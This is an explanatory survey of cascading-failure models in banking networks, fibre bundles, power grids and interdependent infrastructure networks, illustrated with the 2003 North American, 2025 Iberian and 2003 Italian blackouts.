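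The example assumes that creditors lose only what the failed bank cannot pay. In Gai and Kapadia's model, creditors lose the whole loan, so the damage can grow at each step even if the first loss was moderate. In both models, however, a dense network can handle most shocks well but can also collapse completely. In a working paper that preceded the 2015 article, Acemoglu and colleagues add that banks consider how their failure would affect their direct creditors, but not the rest of the network. A bank's own judgement of its links is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the system.

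### What data on real banks show

The evidence on real banks comes mostly from simulated defaults. Researchers take actual or estimated loans between banks, simulate the failure of one bank and count how many others would fail as a result. According to Gai and Kapadia's summary, such studies found relatively little scope for contagion in the United States and the United Kingdom, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

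These estimates may be too low. *A framework for analyzing contagion in banking networks* (2011) notes that data on loans between banks are often not public, so researchers may know how much each bank lends in total but not to whom. The German study used a common solution, called maximum entropy, which assumes that loans are spread as evenly as the totals allow. This also spreads the losses, and *Financial Contagion and Network Structure* (Abduraimova, 2017) lists among the main empirical findings that the method underestimates contagion. Abduraimova also reports that the effect of additional links depends on the size of the shock and on the banks' capital, which fits both models.

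Real banking networks differ from the random network in the simulations. *Systemic Risk* (2019) describes both the size of banks and their number of links as heavy-tailed, with a few very large, highly connected banks. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) reports that when researchers ran Gai and Kapadia's model on heavy-tailed networks, the system withstood random failures better but became more fragile when the best-connected banks failed. *Connectivity, centralisation and 'robustness-yet-fragility' of interbank networks* (Eboli and Teglio, 2023) found a similar result for networks built around a central core, as many national banking systems are. In its simulations, high centralisation with a medium density of links prevented mass failures after small and medium shocks but made them much worse after large ones.

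This weakens one of Gai and Kapadia's arguments. They cite a finding that banks have about 15 links on average. From this and the rarity of contagious crises, they infer that real systems lie near or above the upper edge of the window. But *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) shows, on a model network that imitates real loans between banks, that networks with the same average number of links can differ greatly in how far they amplify a shock, so the average alone cannot show whether a banking system is inside the window. The rarity of past crises is not conclusive either. In *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), the version of their paper that the Bank of England published after the financial crisis, Gai and Kapadia argue that the system's resistance to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future robustness.

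Loans between banks may not be the main channel of contagion. *Understanding Financial Contagion* considers whether loan networks matter as much as researchers first thought, and discusses overlapping portfolios as another channel. Two banks that have never lent to each other can hold the same bonds, and if one has to sell in a hurry, the other's bonds lose value too. A map of loans would not show this link, so assessing a banking system also requires knowing which assets the banks have in common.

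## Following load as it moves from failed parts to working ones

When a power line, a road or a bridge cable fails, the load it carried moves to the parts that still work. Whether they can take it depends on how much spare capacity they have and on which of them receive it. The simplest models divide the load equally among all the survivors, as with the five parallel power lines. Others send it along the shortest remaining routes or distribute it according to the laws of electricity.

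### A bundle of fibres with unequal strengths

The five lines all had the same capacity, but capacities vary in the fibre bundle model, which physicists use to study how materials break. *Introduction to Critical Phenomena through the Fiber Bundle Model of Fracture* (2018) describes the basic version, in which two clamps hold parallel fibres. Each fibre has its own strength and breaks permanently if its load exceeds that strength. Because the clamps are stiff, the surviving fibres share the load equally.

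Suppose 1,000 fibres have strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that 10% are weaker than 0.1, 20% weaker than 0.2, and so on. A total load of 160 puts 0.16 on each fibre and breaks the 160 weakest. The other 840 then carry 0.19 each, which breaks about 30 more, and the next round breaks about 7. The breaking stops when 200 fibres have broken and the remaining 800 carry 0.2 each.

To find the load at which the bundle collapses, let σ be the load per original fibre and *x* the share of fibres that have broken. Each surviving fibre carries σ/(1 − *x*). Because the strengths are evenly spread, the share of fibres too weak to carry this load is also σ/(1 − *x*). The breaking stops when that share equals *x*, so σ = *x*(1 − *x*). The right-hand side is largest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If σ is above 1/4, no value of *x* satisfies the equation, and fibres keep breaking until the whole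 bundle fails. *Fiber Bundle model with Highly Disordered Breaking Thresholds* (2015) gives the same critical load.

| Load per original fibre | Fibres broken when the bundle settles | Propagation rate of one more failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.13 |
| 0.16 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1 |

The propagation rate in the last column is *x*/(1 − *x*), the number of fibres that break directly when one more fails and passes on its load. It reaches 1 at the critical load. At a load of 0.24, one extra failure leads to three in total, compared with 1.3 at a load of 0.16, so the same initial failure does more damage in a heavily loaded system.

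The fibres in this bundle have an average strength of 0.5, but the bundle collapses at half that load per fibre. It would hold twice as much if every fibre had a strength of exactly 0.5. An assessor who knows only the average capacity of a set of components can therefore overestimate how much they can carry together.

Weak fibres do give warning, however. Suppose an engineer replaces them, so that strengths range evenly from 0.6 to 1. No fibre breaks until the load reaches 0.6, but the first failure then has a propagation rate of 1.5 and the whole bundle collapses. This bundle is more than twice as strong as the original, but it has no minor failures before it collapses.

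A collapse can also seem to be ending before it speeds up again. When the original 1,000 fibres carry a load of 260, just above the critical load of 250, they all break in 14 rounds. The number of new breaks falls from 260 in the first round to about 20 in the seventh and eighth, then rises to about 250 in the last. Whitney's simulations of a threshold model showed a similar lull.

*Statistical Physics of Fracture and Earthquake* notes that equal sharing leaves out local concentrations of stress. Other versions of the model pass a broken fibre's load only to its nearest surviving neighbours. In a row of 1,000 fibres, one break then raises the load on each of two neighbours by 50%, whereas equal sharing would raise the load on every surviving fibre by about 0.1%. If nearby components take most of a failed component's load, the assessor needs to know which components receive it.

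### Load that follows the shortest paths

Motter and Lai introduced the standard network model in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy or information along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of shortest paths through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is the tolerance. Motter and Lai remove one node and recalculate the shortest paths. Every node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails, which changes the paths again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded. They measure the damage by how much the largest connected group of nodes has shrunk.

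A ring of five stations, numbered 1 to 5, shows how this works. Traffic takes the shortest path, so each station relays it only between its two neighbours and has a load of 1. If station 5 fails, the ring becomes a chain from 1 to 4. A percolation test would end at this point, with four connected stations. But station 2 now relays traffic between 1 and 3 and between 1 and 4, and station 3 relays it between 1 and 4 and between 2 and 4. Their loads have doubled, so with any tolerance below 100% both fail, and stations 1 and 4 can no longer reach each other.

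Motter and Lai ran the model on scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with an exponent of 3 and an average of two links per node. When they removed a random node, the network stayed almost whole on average, because most nodes carry little load. But when they removed one of the nodes with the highest load, at a tolerance of 20%, the cascade shut down or disconnected more than 60% of the nodes. Even at a tolerance of 100%, when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected group shrank by more than 20%.

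A network of 5,000 nodes with exactly three links each had no cascades at a tolerance of only 5%, whichever node was removed. At the same tolerance, an attack on a scale-free network with a similar number of links left less than 10% of it connected. Random networks were also relatively resistant. A rough calculation for the example network of 1,000 nodes may explain the difference. Its shortest paths are about five steps long, so the average load on a node is about 2,000. If a node with that load failed and ten others took over all its traffic, the load on each would rise by about 10%. In a scale-free network, one hub can carry many times the average load, and no group of ordinary nodes has enough spare capacity to replace it.

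In the connectivity tests, an attacker had to remove several per cent of the nodes to break up a scale-free network, but when load shifts from failed nodes to working ones, removing a single node can be enough. Motter and Lai found the same on a map of 6,474 of the internet's autonomous systems. Random failures rarely started a cascade when the tolerance was above 5%, but removing one heavily loaded system could disconnect more than 20% of the rest at tolerances up to 40%.

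The western US power grid has 4,941 nodes and no large hubs. In the model, removing its best-connected nodes did not start a large cascade, but removing a single node with a high load cut the largest connected group to less than half its original size, even at a tolerance of 100%. Some nodes with few links carry a high load because they lie on a great many shortest paths. Counting links alone would therefore make the grid look safe, so an assessor should rank components by load as well as by number of links.

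These figures depend on strong assumptions. Motter and Lai made capacity proportional to load because spare capacity costs money, but a uniform tolerance excludes the weak components that make a fibre bundle start failing early. They also had every node send the same amount to every other, whereas power flows from generators to consumers. Finally, they assumed that a node fails as soon as its load exceeds its capacity, but a real power line does not fail the moment it exceeds its rating.

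### Where the next overload appears

In the ring of five stations, the overload appeared at stations 2 and 3, not at the failed station's neighbours. Witthaut and Timme (2018), in *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures*, studied how often this happens. They applied Motter and Lai's rules to links instead of nodes, because overloads in power grids usually occur on lines. In one simulation on the layout of the British high-voltage grid, with a tolerance of 50%, the first failure immediately overloaded three lines, which were 3, 5 and 7 steps away from the failed line.

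How far the next overload is from a failed line depends on the detour the traffic takes. If the two ends of the failed line share a neighbour, the lines connecting them to it form a triangle with the failed line. Most of the traffic moves to those two lines, so the next overload is usually on one of them. Without a triangle, the traffic takes a longer detour and can overload lines further away. Overloads therefore stay mostly local in networks with many triangles and short paths.

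Tolerance also affects where lines overload. When it is high, only a large change in flow can overload a line, and large changes are rare except near the failure. Low tolerance allows even the small changes that reach distant parts of the network to cause overloads. Witthaut and Timme conclude that cascades in networks with little redundancy are hard to predict and contain. Checking only the neighbours of a failed part is therefore least reliable in a sparse network with little spare capacity.

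In simulations described by Valdez and colleagues, all the nodes within a small area of a map-like network fail at the start. The overloads then spread outward at a nearly constant speed, which is higher when the tolerance is lower.

### Why electricity does not follow shortest paths

Electricity in a grid flows along every available route at once, in amounts determined by physics. Engineers often calculate these flows with the direct-current approximation, a simplified set of equations for alternating-current grids. Each node has a phase angle θ, which describes the timing of its voltage wave, and each line has a reactance *X*, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. The power flowing from node *i* to node *j* is (θ*i* − θ*j*)/*X*. At every node, the power flowing out minus the power flowing in must equal generation minus consumption. Solving these equations gives the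 flow on every line.

Suppose a power station at A sends 90 megawatts (MW) to a city at B. One line runs directly from A to B, and a detour runs through C. All three lines have the same reactance, so the detour has twice the reactance of the direct line. Both routes span the same difference in voltage angle, so the detour carries 30 MW, half of the direct line's 60 MW. A shortest-path model would put all 90 MW on the direct line.

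The way power divides between routes also doesn't depend on how much each line can carry. Suppose the direct line can carry 100 MW and the detour, which takes a third of any total, can carry only 20 MW. Together they can deliver just 60 MW, because the detour is then full, even though the direct line is still more than half empty. This is why deliberately switching off a line can sometimes help. It also means that adding up the spare capacity of all the lines would overstate what the grid can absorb after a failure.

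The approximation treats the voltage as the same throughout the grid. It also leaves out reactive power, the part of the power that moves back and forth without doing useful work, even though the voltage depends on it.

### How well connectivity predicts a blackout

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested simple network measures against a model of power flows. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard 300-node test grid. From each, they removed up to ten nodes, at random or in one of four deliberate orders, starting with the nodes that had the most connections, carried the most power, carried the least power, or lay on the most shortest paths.

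After each set of removals, they calculated the average distance between nodes and the connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. They then simulated the cascade. Their model calculated the new flows with the direct-current approximation, disconnected lines that stayed heavily overloaded for several seconds, and recalculated the flows after each failure. If part of the grid became separated, its generators adjusted their output slightly. If that was not enough, the model shut down generators or cut off consumers until supply matched demand. They measured the size of the blackout by the amount of demand cut off.

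Deliberate attacks did more damage on average than random failures, by both the simple measures and the simulation. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. The 5% figure contradicts a 2009 claim by Wang and Rong that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures. Their claim had drawn attention from government and the press.

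Connectivity loss was a poor guide to blackout size in individual cases. Across all the simulations on the 40 areas, the correlation between the two was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for only about 23% of the variation in blackout size. The correlation was 0.621 when the best-connected nodes failed and 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues found that connectivity loss roughly indicates the minimum size of a blackout, as one would expect of a percolation test.

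Which attack was worst also depended on the measure. It was removing the nodes that lay on the most shortest paths when judged by average distance, the best-connected nodes when judged by connectivity loss, and the nodes that carried the most power in the simulation. An operator with money to protect ten substations could therefore choose the wrong ones by relying on a connectivity test alone.

Shortest paths are still of some use, since attacks on the nodes that lie on the most of them caused larger blackouts than random failures did. Hines and colleagues used shortest paths only to choose targets and measure distances, so their comparison does not test Motter and Lai's full model. It also compares one kind of model with another, not with real blackouts. Where the two disagree, however, a model that calculates flows with the laws of electricity deserves more trust.

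### Whether overloaded parts fail one at a time or together

Two models with the same grid, capacities and flow equations can give different results if they differ in how many overloaded lines fail at a time. In simulations by Kornbluth and colleagues, the largest blackouts were far larger when all the overloaded lines failed at once than when only the most overloaded line failed in each round.

Lines along the same route become overloaded together, so removing one can keep the others from failing. In the example with stations at A, B and C, suppose the direct line from A to B fails and the two lines of the detour, which can carry 80 MW each, now carry 90 MW. If the model removes both overloaded lines together, C loses all its connections. If it removes only the line from A to C, no power from A reaches C, so the line from C to B is no longer overloaded. C stays connected to B and can draw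 on any generators there.

Valdez and colleagues attribute a disagreement between published models to how many overloaded parts each model removes per round. Models that remove one line per round produce blackouts of many sizes, while those that remove all overloaded parts at once produce mostly very small and very large ones. The right choice depends on how fast parts fail. A line that heats up and sags can take many minutes to fail, which leaves time for flows to settle, but protection relays can disconnect several lines within a second. An assessor who does not know the timing should run the model under both rules and treat the results as a range.

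Both rules assume that flows jump straight from one steady state to the next, but after a sudden loss they swing before settling. For example, a line with a limit of 80 MW might carry 60 MW before the loss and 75 MW once the grid has settled. A steady-state model would class it as safe. But if the flow overshoots the new level by 15 MW, the same amount as the increase, it briefly reaches 90 MW and the relay may disconnect the line. Schäfer and colleagues (2018) studied failures during such transitions. According to Valdez and colleagues' summary, they found that the nodes closest to the first failure tend to fail first if distance takes account of the strength of the lines as well as their number. This gives some idea of how fast a cascade travels, which steady-state models cannot provide.

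Only a small part of a grid may be at risk from a typical cascade. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated cascades on the grid of the United States and southern Canada to find lines that were likely to fail after a disturbance elsewhere. According to Valdez and colleagues, these lines were a small fraction of the total, and the power that consumers lost depended on how close the first failure was to the vulnerable lines, both on the network and on the map. Related work found that the size of a cascade also depends on which components tend to fail together. If these findings hold for other grids, an operator could find the vulnerable lines by simulation and concentrate on them, but would have to update the list whenever the pattern of supply and demand changed.

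### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that at 15:05 the grid in northern Ohio could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the one that happened next. Engineers call this N-1 security, because the grid can lose any one of its N components and keep working. But over the next 36 minutes it lost three major lines, all belonging to the utility FirstEnergy, and at 16:05 it lost a fourth.

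| Time | Line | Load as a share of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | about 120% | Relay reacted to the overload as if it were a short circuit |

An overload model that used the official ratings would not have predicted any of the first three failures. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space below its lines, so the lines' real capacity was lower than their ratings. The three failures were partly common-cause, because inadequate tree trimming contributed to all of them, and partly a cascade, because the loss of each line pushed more current through the others and made them sag lower.

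The ratings were doubtful for other reasons. FirstEnergy's calculations for many lines assumed a cooling wind of 1.9 metres per second, but the wind at some places near Akron that afternoon was 0.6 or less. For the Sammis–Star line, FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit of electrical load), while a neighbouring utility and two regional coordinators used 1,076. A tolerance calculated from such figures could be badly wrong, so an assessor should check how the owner arrived at them.

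Once the three lines were out, events followed the overload models more closely. Power moved to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, sixteen of which eventually failed after sagging into objects below them. One of them, Dale–West Canton, carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Sammis–Star disconnected two seconds later. The investigators identify this loss as the point when a regional problem became a cascade across the northeast. For the next three minutes, the lines in Ohio still failed slowly enough for the flows to settle after each loss, as a steady-state model assumes.

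Power flows then began to swing. Around 16:10:40, the flow across the border between Ontario and Michigan reversed within half a second, from 3,700 MW westbound to 2,100 MW eastbound. Relays treated such surges as faults and disconnected more lines, until the northeast had split off from the rest of the eastern grid and broken into islands. Of the roughly 510 generating units that shut down, 84% did so after these islands had formed, many because supply and demand no longer matched. A model of line overloads can therefore explain how this blackout started but not most of its final extent.

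It also leaves out the control room. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14, and the operators did not know. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, they dismissed the report because their screens showed no alarm. The regional coordinator's monitoring software was also effectively out of service for most of the afternoon, at first because of missing data. An analyst fixed this but forgot to turn the automatic updates back on. As a result, nobody restored N-1 security after the first line failed, although operators are supposed to do so within 30 minutes.

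According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have averted the blackout. The operators would have had time to do this if they had known the state of their grid. Like the five lines with a capacity of 26, the grid could survive one loss but not several in a row without any response. Operators can respond promptly only if they can see the problem, so an assessor who simulates a prompt response should also run the simulation without it.

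### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed for a different reason. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that all the operators' calculations that morning showed that the grid was N-1 secure.

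Lines that carry little power tend to raise the voltage, while generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power. That morning the flow of power in the grid had begun to oscillate. Spanish and French operators stopped the oscillations, but their measures also reduced the load on some lines, so the voltage rose. It stayed within the permitted range at first, but Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left only a narrow margin before generators would disconnect to protect themselves.

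Little was available to bring the voltage down. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when their output fell they absorbed less. Some conventional generators did not provide the support the rules required. Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

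The first major loss came at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. Small generators such as rooftop solar panels disconnected too, so local networks drew more power from the main grid. This reduced the load on some of the grid's lines and raised the voltage further. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

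Automatic systems cut off consumers as designed, but ENTSO-E concludes that this could not stop the collapse because the problem was overvoltage. Cutting demand helps when there is too little generation or when lines are overloaded. It can also leave lines more lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines were part of the problem here.

None of the overload models in this section would have predicted this cascade. In Motter and Lai's model, a component that loses load only becomes safer. The direct-current approximation could show how flows changed after each generator disconnected, but not why the next one disconnected, because it leaves out voltage. Detecting the danger requires the full alternating-current equations and the actual settings of the protection equipment. The expert panel found that many of these settings differed from the requirements or did not match the needs of the system.

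The fibre bundle model may be a better guide to this blackout than the more detailed models, if "load" stands for voltage. Generators disconnected at different voltages, and each disconnection raised the voltage for others. The narrow margin between the permitted voltage and the disconnection voltage corresponds to a low tolerance. The analogy is loose, since voltage varies from place to place, but it suggests identifying, in any assessment, which quantity gets worse for the remaining parts when one part shuts down to protect itself.

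ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind, but a second followed. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

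## Systems that depend on one another

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity from the grid. A failure in one can therefore cause failures in the other, which can then cause more failures in the first. Testing either network alone will miss this. Researchers disagree about whether connecting two systems makes large failures more or less likely.

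### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) sets out the standard model. Two networks, A and B, have the same number of nodes. A dependency link joins each node in A to one partner in B, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it is cut off from the giant component of its own network.

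Suppose network A is the example network of 1,000 nodes with an average of four links each, and network B is a second random network of the same size and average degree. The nodes of A are paired at random with the nodes of B. If 500 randomly chosen nodes in A then fail, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give the following cascade.

| Round | What happens | Pairs still working |
|---|---|---|
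| Start | 500 nodes fail in A, and so do their partners in B | 500 |
| 1 | About 100 of A's remaining nodes have lost contact with its giant component and fail with their partners | about 400 |
| 2 | B has different links, so the loss of those partners cuts off about 145 more nodes there | about 255 |
| 3 | The loss of their partners cuts off about 125 more nodes in A | about 130 |
| 4 | B no longer has a giant component | none |

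A single network would have stopped after the first round, with about 400 nodes still in its giant component.

A pair of random networks with the same average degree *k* collapses when the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls below 2.4554/*k*. (The preprint's abstract gives 2.445, apparently a misprint.) This threshold is 0.61 for the example pair and 0.25 for a single network, so the pair can lose only 39% of its nodes before it collapses, compared with 75% for the single network.

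| Nodes removed at random | Still working in a single network | Pairs still working |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 870 | about 840 |
| 250 | about 705 | about 635 |
| 350 | about 590 | about 460 |
| 380 | about 550 | about 370 |
| 390 | about 540 | none |

Just before the collapse, about 31% of the node pairs still work. In networks this small, the breaking point varies by a few percentage points from one pair of networks to another, so near that point the same number of failures can collapse one pair but not another.

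### Why the collapse is sudden

The giant component of a single network can shrink to almost nothing before it disappears, but when two networks are coupled, the surviving group disappears while it is still sizeable. A pair of interdependent nodes, one in each network, can belong to that group only if each node has a link to it within its own network.

Suppose the group contained only 1% of all pairs. If each node has four links, a node in A would have about a 4% chance of a link to the group, and so would its partner in B. The chance that both have such a link is about 0.15%, which is too low to keep the group at 1%. In a single network, the 4% chance is enough to sustain a group of that size as long as slightly more than a quarter of all nodes still work.

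If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and *M* is the share of pairs that work at the end, then *M* = *p*(1 − exp(−4*M*))². When *p* is below 0.61, the only solution is *M* = 0. The formula for a single network is the same, except that the bracket is not squared.

The collapse can take many rounds. After 390 nodes are removed, the second round destroys about 90 pairs and the tenth only about 5. Losses then increase again until nothing is left, as in an overloaded fibre bundle.

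### Why hubs stop helping

A single scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3 can lose almost all its nodes at random without breaking apart. Buldyrev and colleagues show that when two such networks are coupled, there is a threshold of node loss beyond which they break apart. In their simulations, all with an average degree of four, networks with more varied degrees collapsed after losing fewer nodes.

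One reason they give is that a hub in network A may depend on a node in network B that has only one or two links and is easy to cut off, and the hub fails when that node does. The other is that, if the average degree is fixed, a network with hubs must have more nodes with few links.

Alone, the rewired example network with 50 hubs can lose 95% of its nodes before it collapses. If it is coupled at random to a second network of the same kind, the equations predict complete collapse at a loss of about 23%. Even 150 failures would leave only about 220 working pairs, whereas the single network would keep about 800 nodes. An assessor who finds that a system tolerates random failure because of its hubs should therefore check what those hubs depend on.

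### When only some nodes depend on the other network

In real systems, some nodes can work without the other network, for instance because they have a backup power supply. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) modelled this in *Interdependent networks* by making only a share of the nodes in each network dependent on the other. When that share was small enough, the giant component shrank gradually to zero as the initial failure grew, as it does in a single network. Failures still spread back and forth between the networks, but a slightly larger initial failure no longer caused a working system to collapse completely.

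If all of B's nodes depend on A, and both are random networks with the same average degree, the collapse is sudden when more than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B. At that threshold, with an average degree of four, B loses its giant component once about 54% of A's nodes have failed, while about a fifth of A's nodes still work.

This may not help systems whose links are all short. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) considers two square lattices whose nodes link only to their nearest neighbours, and finds that any dependence between the lattices makes the collapse sudden. A single lattice can lose 41% of its nodes before collapsing, but a fully dependent pair can lose only 17%. Power lines and cables also tend to join nearby places, so an assessor should not take the 21% figure as a safe limit for infrastructure.

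### When a communication network helps to stop a cascade

In the models so far, a connection between the networks can only do harm. But a grid's communication network also lets operators see and relieve an overload. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) included this benefit in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*.

Korkali and colleagues used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and calculated its flows with the direct-current approximation. The communication network was a copy of the grid with 10% of its link ends moved at random. After each simulated minute, a control centre collected data from the grid nodes it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines. The researchers made 5% of the nodes fail at random, ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, and varied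 the share of grid nodes connected to the communication network.

They tried three versions. In the first, communication nodes had batteries and kept working through a blackout. In the second, a communication node could fail when its grid node lost power, with a probability equal to the share of local demand cut off. In both versions, the grid kept supplying at least half of its demand more often when more grid nodes had a connection. In the third version, generation and demand at a grid node also shut down as soon as its communication node failed, and more connections made the grid less robust. When they ran the model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same networks, having no connections was best.

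The third version is closest to what Buldyrev and colleagues assumed, and it leads to the same conclusion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a substation that loses its communications also stops supplying power. Korkali and colleagues consider this unrealistic because industry standards aim to prevent it. An assessor can check whether it would happen in a particular grid.

However, the setup of the comparison favours coupling. Without connections, nobody in the simulation controls the grid, so the results mainly show that a control system is worth having even if it sometimes fails, and most real grids already have one. The simulated control centre also receives correct data from every node it can reach and always chooses the best response, unlike the operators in Ohio in 2003.

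The simulations also suggest that the result about hubs may not hold generally. Scale-free networks were the most robust type in every model Korkali and colleagues tried, including the coupled one from Buldyrev and colleagues. This is probably because the communication network was nearly a copy of the grid, so a hub's partner was usually a hub too.

### When two networks share their load

Two power grids can also be connected by lines that carry load from one to the other. Each grid can work without these lines, so they are not dependency links. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this case with a sandpile model. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall on random nodes. When a node has as many grains as links, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A small share of the grains disappears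 as they move, so the network never fills up.

One study simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, with each node having three links inside its own network. Increasing the number of links between the networks from about 2 to about 150 made a cascade through more than half of a network about 70% less likely. Adding more links beyond that raised the chance again. The first links help because they divert load to the other network, which usually absorbs it. With too many links, load returns more easily, and large cascades in one network spread to the other more often.

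The number of links that is best for one network is not best for the whole system. In this model, every new link between the networks adds capacity at both ends, so the two networks together hold more load and their largest joint cascades grow. When Brummitt and colleagues had each new link replace one inside a network, keeping total capacity the same, the largest joint cascades did not grow significantly, so the harm to the whole system came mostly from the additional load. Anyone assessing a planned interconnector should ask whether it will serve as a reserve or carry extra trade all the time.

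The best level of interconnection also depends on which failures the owner wants to avoid. Small cascades were rarest when the networks were separate, so an operator who judged by minor incidents would choose isolation and accept more large cascades. The best level may also differ between two owners. When one network had three links per node and the other had four, the first did best with about 5% of its nodes connected to the other network, and the second did best with about 30%.

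Brummitt and colleagues found a similar benefit using the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States. Increasing the number of connecting lines from 0 to 8 and then to 16 reduced the largest cascades within one of the grids. But load in their sandpile model does not flow like electricity, so a grid operator cannot use these figures to decide how many lines to build. Korkali and colleagues found no intermediate optimum in any of their models, but none of those models included links that share load between networks.

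### Which assumptions separate the results

The word "coupling" covers different things in these models.

| Model | What a connection between the networks does | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues; Parshani and colleagues | Makes a node fail when its partner fails | The pair breaks apart sooner, and suddenly if the dependence is strong |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Carries excess load to the other network | Large cascades in one network become rarer, then more common; the largest joint cascades grow |
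| Korkali and colleagues, first two versions | Lets a control centre see and relieve overloads | Large blackouts become rarer |
| Korkali and colleagues, third version | Does the same, but also shuts down a grid node that loses its communications | Large blackouts become more common |

These results can all be right because they concern different questions. None supports a general rule that coupling is dangerous or safe. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) notes that real coupled systems often contain both dependency links and ordinary connecting links. In its model, which includes both, the giant component can shrink suddenly and then decline gradually to zero.

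An assessor therefore has to classify the connections before counting them. For each one, the assessor needs to know whether the node at one end stops working when the node at the other end fails, how soon it stops, and whether the connection is useful during a cascade.

### Italy, 28 September 2003

The Italian blackout of 2003 is the usual real-world example of failure spreading between two networks. In their review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), several of whom developed the model, attribute the blackout to the coupling between the power and communication networks. Their evidence is a map of Italy on which one failed power station shuts down four communication servers. Three more servers then lose contact with the rest, the power stations connected to them fail, and the failures continue until more than half of the system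 is down.

But the map shows a run of the model rather than what happened that night. Although the locations are real, the modellers assumed that each server depended on the nearest power station and that stations shut down when their servers failed.

The official inquiry gives a different account. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, begins with a Swiss line, Mettlen–Lavorgo, that touched a tree at 03:01. Operators tried to reconnect it, but an automatic device blocked them because the voltage angles at its two ends differed by 42 degrees, above the limit of 30. The line's load moved to other lines, including Sils–Soazza, which then carried about 110% of its nominal capacity, a load it could carry safely for about 15 minutes.

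Under its checklist for this failure, the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, was supposed to ask Italy to turn off the pumps that fill its storage reservoirs. The pumps were drawing about 3,500 megawatts (MW), and the Italian operator, GRTN, could have had them stopped within about five minutes. Instead, ETRANS telephoned ten minutes after the first failure and asked for a reduction of only 300 MW. GRTN completed the reduction ten minutes later, but it was not enough. At 03:25 the Sils–Soazza line also touched a tree and disconnected, and within about 12 seconds Italy lost its connections to the rest of the European grid.

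The communication failure in this case was between people. ETRANS maintains that it told GRTN about the failed line and the overload, while GRTN maintains that it heard only the request for 300 MW. Neither gave the investigators a recording.

After the separation, Italy was short of about 6,650 MW, roughly a quarter of its supply. Automatic systems shut down pumps and cut off consumers, which reduced demand by about 10,900 MW. That would have been enough if Italy's own power stations had kept running. But the voltage had collapsed in the north during the separation, and generators disconnected for many reasons, including low frequency and turbine faults, which removed about another 7,500 MW of supply. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the frequency fell to 47.5 hertz, the level at which the remaining generators disconnected to prevent damage. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003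 blackout*, likewise attributes the collapse to the sudden loss of imports and to automatic cuts in demand that could not restore the balance.

UCTE compares this with an incident in May 1993, when most of Italy also separated from its neighbours and lost 4,100 MW of imports. That time the automatic cuts worked and the frequency settled at about 48.8 hertz. UCTE says the main difference was that the 1993 separation did not make the grid unstable.

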